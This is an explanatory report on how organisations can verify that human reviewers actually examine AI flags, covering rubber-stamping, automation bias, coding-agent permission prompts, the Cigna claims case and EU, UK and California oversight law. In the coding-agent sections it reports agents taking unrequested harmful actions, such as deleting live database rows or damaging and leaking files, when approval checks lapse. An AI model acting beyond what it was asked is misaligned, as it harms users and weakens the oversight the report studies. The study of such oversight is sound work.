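# Verifying That a Human Overseer Attended to What an AI Flagged

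## What it means for a reviewer to have attended to a flag

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and can step in when it goes wrong. Oversight often starts with a flag, which is a warning or a request for approval that the system sends to a person, the reviewer, who must decide on it. Such arrangements exist in medicine, lending and public administration, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.

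An organisation that has people review AI flags usually has a record that each flag was sent and that the reviewer clicked something, but it is much harder to establish whether the reviewer read the flag and thought about it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways of checking oversight. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer was trained and whether there is a stop button, or can watch people at work to see whether they detect bad outputs and override them. The checklist is far cheaper, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers catch no bad outputs.

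The running example is a welfare office where an AI system screens benefit claims and sends one official 200 flags a day, typically because a claimant's income records conflict with the income on the form. In 4 of the 200 cases something is seriously wrong, and the official should stop the claim. The other 196 have a harmless explanation, so the official should dismiss the flag and let the claim through. The numbers are fictional, but the setting is plausible. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) also uses conflicting income records as its example of a case that a system should pass to a person.

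### From delivery to action

Researchers on warnings have long divided the path from a warning to a response into stages. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) lists the five stages in the model that security researchers typically use: people must notice the warning, comprehend it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it, and then behave as its issuer intended. Designers can use the model to find which stage fails and therefore what to repair. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) adapted the model to computer security and split noticing into two steps: the user's attention must switch to the message, then stay there long enough for the user to process it.

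Software must first deliver an AI flag to the reviewer, which adds steps at the start. An auditor can usefully distinguish six steps.

| Step | What happens | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The flag reaches the queue that the reviewer works from | A receipt from the reviewer's end of the system |
| Display | The flag appears on the reviewer's screen | A log of what the screen showed, and when |
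| Looking | The reviewer's eyes rest on the flag | A recording of gaze |
| Noticing | The reviewer becomes aware of the flag | The reviewer can report, straight afterwards, that it was there |
| Understanding | The reviewer grasps what the flag says may be wrong | A correct account of it in the reviewer's own words |
| Action | The reviewer decides, and the decision takes effect | The logged decision, and a claim that stops or proceeds accordingly |

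A reviewer has attended to a flag when they have looked at it, noticed it and understood it. Most organisations have evidence only about the steps before and after these three, and evidence that one step happened is only weak evidence that an adjacent step did.

Even delivery can fail while the record looks complete. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), describes such a case. Between October 2020 and June 2021, a new hospital record system sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a holding queue that the staff did not know about. To the doctors who signed them, the orders appeared to have gone through. Clinicians who later reviewed the cases identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. In one, nobody scheduled a follow-up appointment for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, who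 later phoned a crisis line with a razor in hand. These orders came from doctors rather than an AI, but a log of the flags an AI sent would likewise not show that any of them arrived.

Delivery, in turn, does not show that anyone opened the message. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (2020) examined one month of radiology reports for patients already discharged from an Australian emergency department, before the hospital had an electronic system for acknowledging results. Of the 1,654 reports, 70.6% had documented evidence of acknowledgement. Doctors may well have read some of the remaining 487, but the hospital had no way to tell which.

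A reviewer may also never look at a flag on the screen. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon. Clutter makes this worse. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011), primary care clinicians complained that alerts about abnormal test results were mixed in with a large number of others, many of which they thought unnecessary. Even a recording of the reviewer's gaze would not prove that they noticed the flag, because people sometimes look straight at a thing without noticing it.

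Noticing without understanding is common too. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies of the message a browser shows when a connection that should be private may not be. When experimenters asked people to describe this warning shortly after they had seen it, one answered, "I accepted the use of cookies." That person had noticed a message and responded to it without knowing what it was about.

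The last gap is that a reviewer can act correctly without understanding the flag. Felt and colleagues redesigned the warning for Google's Chrome browser, with plain wording, a bright blue button for the safe choice and a dull grey text link for the risky one. The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. But comprehension barely changed, and across 7,537 survey responses it was low for every browser's wording, including the new one. The layout had steered people to the right action without teaching them why it was right. So a correct decision in the welfare office's log is poor evidence that the official understood the flag, especially when "dismiss" is the correct answer 196 times out of 200.

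### Two forms of rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means deciding on a flag without examining it. It takes two forms, and they do opposite kinds of damage.

One way a reviewer can fail to attend to a flag is by clicking past it. An official checking a claim might close the warning without reading it, and the claim then goes through with whatever was wrong with it. In a laboratory experiment that Felt and colleagues describe, 15 of 22 participants clicked through a browser's security warning without stopping to read it.

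The other is approving a recommendation without reading it. If the system adds "refuse this claim" to each flag and the official approves, the harm falls on the claimants whose cases the system got wrong. Something close to this happened in Australia between 2016 and 2019 under Robodebt, a scheme that compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

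An auditor who looks only at how often a reviewer agrees with the AI will misjudge one of two forms of inattention. An official who clicks past every warning without reading it never agrees with the AI, and one who endorses every recommendation without reading it always does.

### Why reviewers stop examining flags

Laziness is a poor explanation for most of this. Three well-studied effects push conscientious people in the same direction.

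Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says without checking it enough. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system failed to detect it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system when it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both. Correct computer alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out that it is rational to attend to other work when a system is reliable, and that a long run without bad consequences can then lead to what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".

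Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research in which activity in the visual processing centre fell as people repeatedly saw security warnings. The response recovers after a period without the warnings, and varying their appearance slows the decline. People who learn to ignore warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. Seeing 196 harmless flags a day trains the benefits official to ignore the other four.

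Rarity by itself also makes people miss more. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people searching images missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half the images and 30% when one appeared in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies showing the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport screeners, whose real targets turn up in well under 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Serious flags make up 2% of the official's day, close to the 1% rate at which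 people missed 30% of targets. But reading a claim file is a different task from searching an image, so the 30% miss rate is a reason for worry but doesn't predict how many flags the official will miss.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A reviewer who reads no flags can be more accurate than one who reads them all. If only 4 of 200 flagged claims are serious, an official who dismisses every flag unread is right about 196 of them, or 98%. A colleague who reads every flag, stops 3 of the 4 serious claims and mistakenly stops 10 harmless ones is right about 189, or 94.5%.

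Two other measures correct this. The catch rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly stops. Both are needed, because an official who endorsed a recommendation to stop every claim would have a perfect catch rate despite stopping every harmless claim too.

| Official's behaviour | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
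|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses all 200 unread | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops all 200 unread | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops 20 at random, unread (on average) | 88.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Reads all 200, stops 3 serious and 10 harmless | 94.5% | 75% | 5.1% |

The two rates are equal in each of the unread rows because someone who decides without looking at the content will, on average, stop serious and harmless claims equally often. Only a gap between the rates indicates that something in the flag or the file influenced the decision.

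This approach comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell problems from non-problems (sensitivity, or d′) and how much evidence the person wants before acting (the criterion). Sensitivity is z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3, for the official who reads, and 0 for the one who stops claims at random. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) cautions anyone comparing designs that two AI interfaces can produce the same overall performance but different errors, because they shift how much evidence people demand before acting. Domain expertise did not protect people from this shift.

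With four serious flags a day, each miss lowers the day's catch rate by 25 points, so a single day's rate is weak evidence about any reviewer.

### Competence and authority

A reviewer whose two rates are equal may still have read every word. Useful oversight requires attention, but an attentive reviewer can lack the competence to judge or the authority to intervene.

In the Basque Country, police and judges use a scoring tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to weigh them, so the problem was competence, which reading the scores more carefully would not fix.

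Poland's employment service is an example of reviewers lacking authority. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisors were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they were overworked and short of guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In such an office, an advisor who studied every profile could leave the same records as one who opened none.

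Sterz and colleagues build these distinctions into a definition. An overseer is effective only if they have causal power over the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Keeping one's attention on the task falls under self-control, and authority falls under causal power. Under this definition, someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because, in their view, it makes the other conditions easier to meet. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a breakdown that suits an audit better. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires a feasible action and an overseer with the permission, skill and willingness to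 take it.

In the welfare office, those distinctions become separate checks. The first is to give the official one serious claim, ample time and an explicit request to examine it. If the official still cannot see what is wrong, the likely problem is competence, or missing information in the file. If the official sees it and presses "stop", the second check is whether the payment actually stops. If an official passes both checks but still lets serious claims through on an ordinary day, the problem is probably attention, or incentives like those under Robodebt.

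## How often people approve AI requests without examining them

Much of the direct evidence on rubber-stamping comes from coding agents, AI systems that write programs and run commands on the user's computer. Before taking an action that could do damage, these agents typically flag it in a permission prompt and wait for the user, as the reviewer, to allow or refuse it.

### One dangerous command per session

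Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code, reports the largest experiment on these prompts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

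Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode, a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it flags as harmful, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so 110 got past both.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Approval fatigue, the decline in care that comes with answering many approval requests, would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and part of the drop would come from that difference rather than from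 fatigue.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to other settings. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. That probably made them more careless than usual, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The prompt also didn't tell them that the command was dangerous, so the experiment cannot separate the 910 who approved it into those who read it but missed the danger and those who clicked without looking.

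Anthropic also had a product change to justify. From August 14, 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so the classifier took over most of the decisions users had been making. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests do not make people safe, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands run.

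These limitations don't easily explain the result. Even if people rejected dangerous commands on their own projects three times as often as these testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

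Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, which set out what the agent intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, though they almost never refuse a command. Plans come up less often, and a user can usually tell from reading one whether it matches what they wanted. A permission prompt shows a single command in the middle of other work, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. The contrast suggests that how closely people examine a request depends heavily on its form and frequency.

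Rejection rates don't measure attention directly. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user who rejects a plan may just prefer another approach. Comparing attention to plans with attention to commands would require knowing how many of each deserved rejection.

Many users have arranged not to be asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. An auditor should therefore find out whether an "approved" entry in a log records a click or a rule that someone wrote months earlier, because the two need different fixes and a better prompt won't help a user who never sees it.

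Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already singled out. It had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something the user had not explicitly requested that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sessions were already suspicious, but it indicates that harmful actions get through manual approval in real work as well as in a test environment.

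### What developers say about their own reviewing

Developers describe themselves as more careful than those numbers imply. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said they do with permission requests | Share |
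|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

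These are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. But respondents also described a more sensible strategy than reading everything or nothing. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Skimming most requests and reading the risky ones works only if the risky ones stand out. Anthropic's testers approved more than six in seven of the commands that the company considered clearly dangerous, so risky requests often seem not to stand out.

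Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating past approvals as a guide to what someone wants. Some tools learn from a user's decisions which requests to stop asking about. If the user clicked "allow" because they were tired or facing a deadline, the tool will learn a preference the user never had.

In a second interview study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result afterwards, but rarely watched it work. Many relied on shortcuts when reviewing the result. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, or skimmed the output for anything odd.

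Some developers did review closely. One reported reading and approving every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and had also reviewed every line of the code, which "looked legit". Both would look equally thorough in the review record.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or having a flaw that would let them do so. Missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge, and some reports fall into both groups. For example,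 a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

People post about disasters but rarely about uneventful approvals, so these counts can't show how often approvals go wrong. They are more useful for distinguishing types of failure. In the 80 reports, no reviewer was looking, while in many of the 31, a reviewer could have read the whole prompt and still approved it.

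### Checking the work and still missing the error

The most detailed controlled evidence on why people accept wrong AI output also comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. Participants were told plainly in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. For example, when the task was to add up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

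Of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a usable result, the participants fixed the defect in 28 and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Very few participants had handed over the code without examining it. The researchers reconstructed what each participant did beforehand, and the 43 failures break down as follows.

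| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Ran general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Only the first row looks like rubber-stamping in the strict sense. The largest group took steps that would look like diligence in an activity log, such as asking the agent to check its own code, but none of those steps could have exposed the fault. To find the refund error by testing, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then check whether the balance came to zero.

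Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, which reminded them that the agent could be wrong. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

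A shorter reminder seems to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reminder may wear off before the welfare official reaches a serious flag, because the official sees an average of 49 harmless flags for every serious one.

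The problem also occurs outside program code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. People who checked its work using the usual step-by-step log missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

The best-documented case outside software is Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, March 2023) uses internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe a system called PxDx. An algorithm flags claims for tests and procedures that Cigna does not accept for the stated diagnosis. Former employees said that company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches without seeing the patient's records, and one former Cigna doctor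 said, "We literally click and submit."

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents ProPublica reviewed. At that rate, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

An average review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that reviewers usually did not read the patients' files, because nobody can even open a file that quickly. In most organisations, review times are long enough that the reviewer may or may not have examined the request.

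Cigna replied that the software only matches billing codes against its published coverage policies. The company said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and takes place after treatment, and that the doctor can resubmit the bill with a corrected code or appeal. According to Cigna, no patient goes without care because of the process, though some get a bill they did not expect.

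Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a California federal court in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse Cigna of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The 1.2-second figure comes from the company's own documents, but the claim that such a review is unlawful is an allegation.

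Cigna's defence is partly reasonable. If a fixed rule settles whether a code qualifies, a doctor who studied the file might have little to add. But in that case the rule determines the outcome, so an auditor should examine the rule and its error rate rather than count the doctor's signature as human review. The doctors also stopped looking at the files even though PxDx was a comparatively easy test of human review, because it is much simpler than a modern AI system and its reasoning is easier to check.

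In the coding cases, a reviewer who approves a risky action may well suffer the damage personally. At Cigna, the doctors were approving denials, so the harm from a wrong click fell on a patient the doctor never met, not on the doctor.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove inattention

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, while granting that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The second point weakens the first, because if 3% of an agent's requests are bad, a flawless reviewer approves the other 97%. A perfect official in the welfare office would let 98% of the flagged claims through, which is a higher rate than Claude Code's.

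An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests unless we know how many requests should have been refused. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the right answer was known in advance, so the experiment could measure how often people caught the swap. That catch rate is much better evidence of poor reviewing than the 97% approval rate.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't calculate how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which users refuse prompts in general, they would have been more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. Their sensitivity would have been about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that the content made no difference. That would be poor reviewing, but it would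 mean that at least some of the testers were reading the prompts. This is only a rough guide, because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

In a smaller experiment, people approved most requests but still discriminated between them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They allowed 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of the others, which gives an overall approval rate of about 73% and a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8.

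Even the 40% figure overstates their carelessness, because 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for that call, but many people might welcome it. They approved about a third of the other unrequested actions.

Several features of Yan's experiment may explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount of money or the recipient, and the session lasted only 18 actions. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, and people find what they are looking for more easily when it is common. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each feature contributed.

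A more troubling result came from a second group of 35 in the same experiment, who could set standing rules telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action saw no prompts about it, and because some participants joined the second group without random assignment. Still, people who want to be asked evidently don't always examine the request.

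Approving without reading can also be reasonable. Some of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when the agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage. A user who approves everything may also be supervising by interrupting the agent when needed. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run a whole session without individual approvals about 20% of the time. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, people check fewer individual actions as they gain experience but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. Such a user's approval log would show no refusals, so an auditor would have to look at the interruptions to see whether the user had been paying attention.

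## Deciding what the reviewer must be able to show

An approval log with no refusals could come from a careful reviewer or a careless one, so an organisation has to decide in advance what further evidence it will collect. The law sets a minimum. Some rules require only that a reviewer be able to examine cases, others require the reviewer to examine each one, and few give much detail on how to prove that the examination took place.

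### The EU AI Act: being able to oversee

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, is mainly about the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it, and supply it so that overseers "are enabled" to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

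These are all capacities, so a provider could meet them all and still sell the system to an office where nobody opens a flag. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak safeguard, because people can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues often handed over faulty code despite a plain warning about the limits of the supplied checks.

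The welfare office in the running example would be a deployer. *Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. None of these duties requires the office to show that its official read a particular flag. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

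A provider can make the duty stricter by telling deployers, in its instructions for use, to examine every flag. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so skipping the examination would then be a breach.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, and *Article 12* in the European Commission's edition requires the system to be able to log who they were. This comes close to requiring both attention to the individual case and proof of it, but two names in a log show only who was responsible, not that either person compared the faces. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

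None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so the welfare office would have to comply by the earlier date. Its official's involvement would not exempt it, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk.

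Technical standards may eventually require more than capacity. The German standards body DIN published the draft European standard on human oversight in August 2026, as part of the series *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, and others on interventions triggered by an alert, the time available to react, and overload. Public consultation closed on 7 October, and the final text may differ. In the meantime, national authorities have provided some of the missing guidance, including the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA.

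### Data protection law: taking part in each decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article has exceptions, but an organisation that wants to stay outside it altogether has to show that a human took part in the decision.

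In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so a click is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also ask organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, but one such record could describe the process for thousands of cases without showing what the reviewer did in any of them.

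The EU's Court of Justice further limited rubber-stamping in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, if the welfare official almost always follows the AI's recommendation, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision.

For years, Article 22 had little practical effect. HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) suggested that claimants were reluctant to pay for the litigation that would establish what its terms mean. But in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver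 deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. The regulator said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, and Uber said it would appeal. The case shows that failing to provide human review can lead to a large fine, but it does not settle how much attention makes a review adequate.

The UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This new wording took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

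In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the discretion to alter the outcome. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Reviewers should meet these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved.

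Of the general rules on human review considered here, this one comes closest to requiring both attention and proof. But a record might contain too little to show that the reviewer paid attention. In the ICO's own example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. A manager who issued the warning without reviewing the data could leave the same entry in the file.

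The draft is also not final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO has separately asked companies for evidence on AI agents. That evidence will feed into a statutory code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

The UK also changed the consequences of failing the test. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the law has replaced a prohibition with exceptions with a right of challenge and other safeguards. A British office that cannot show meaningful involvement may therefore still be acting lawfully if it lets claimants contest the decision and provides the other safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health records in a disability claim.

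Under the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the output, "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets these conditions, the rules' notice and opt-out requirements do not apply to the technology. The definition requires the reviewer to attend to the case but does not require a record of that attention. The rules cover businesses rather than public agencies, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

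| Rule | Ability to examine cases | Attention to each case | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Only if the provider's instructions prescribe it | System logs, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Required | Two people must verify each match | The log must be able to identify them |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Needed for the involvement to count | Needed for the involvement to count | A record of the degree and stage of involvement |
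| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft guidance | Needed for the involvement to count | Needed every time | A record of how the person was involved |
| California's rules | Needed for the involvement to count | Needed for the involvement to count | None in the definition |

Under the last three rules, an organisation benefits from saying that a person made the decision, so it has a reason to overstate the person's role, and its own account of its reviewing deserves some suspicion. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. But A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO looked at recruitment practices among more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated tools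 without effective human oversight. The two groups of organisations differ, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other.

### Whether anyone can test these duties

Langer and colleagues argue that traditional compliance testing is a poor fit for human oversight. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but whether an overseer "remains aware" of a bias depends on the overseer's state of mind. The problem extends beyond Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

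A common response is to turn the law into a longer checklist. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to translate Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for providers of recruitment systems. Providers can use such questions to find a badly designed review step before anyone uses it, but not to learn what a recruiter does with the two-hundredth application of the week.

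Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is the right goal, but measuring it requires knowing what would have happened without the reviewer, which no single case file records. They also distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the human or the AI would alone. An auditor needs to know which of these the organisation is aiming for. The welfare official's job is to detect errors, so testing how quickly the official can take over from a crashed system would not show whether the official can do that job.

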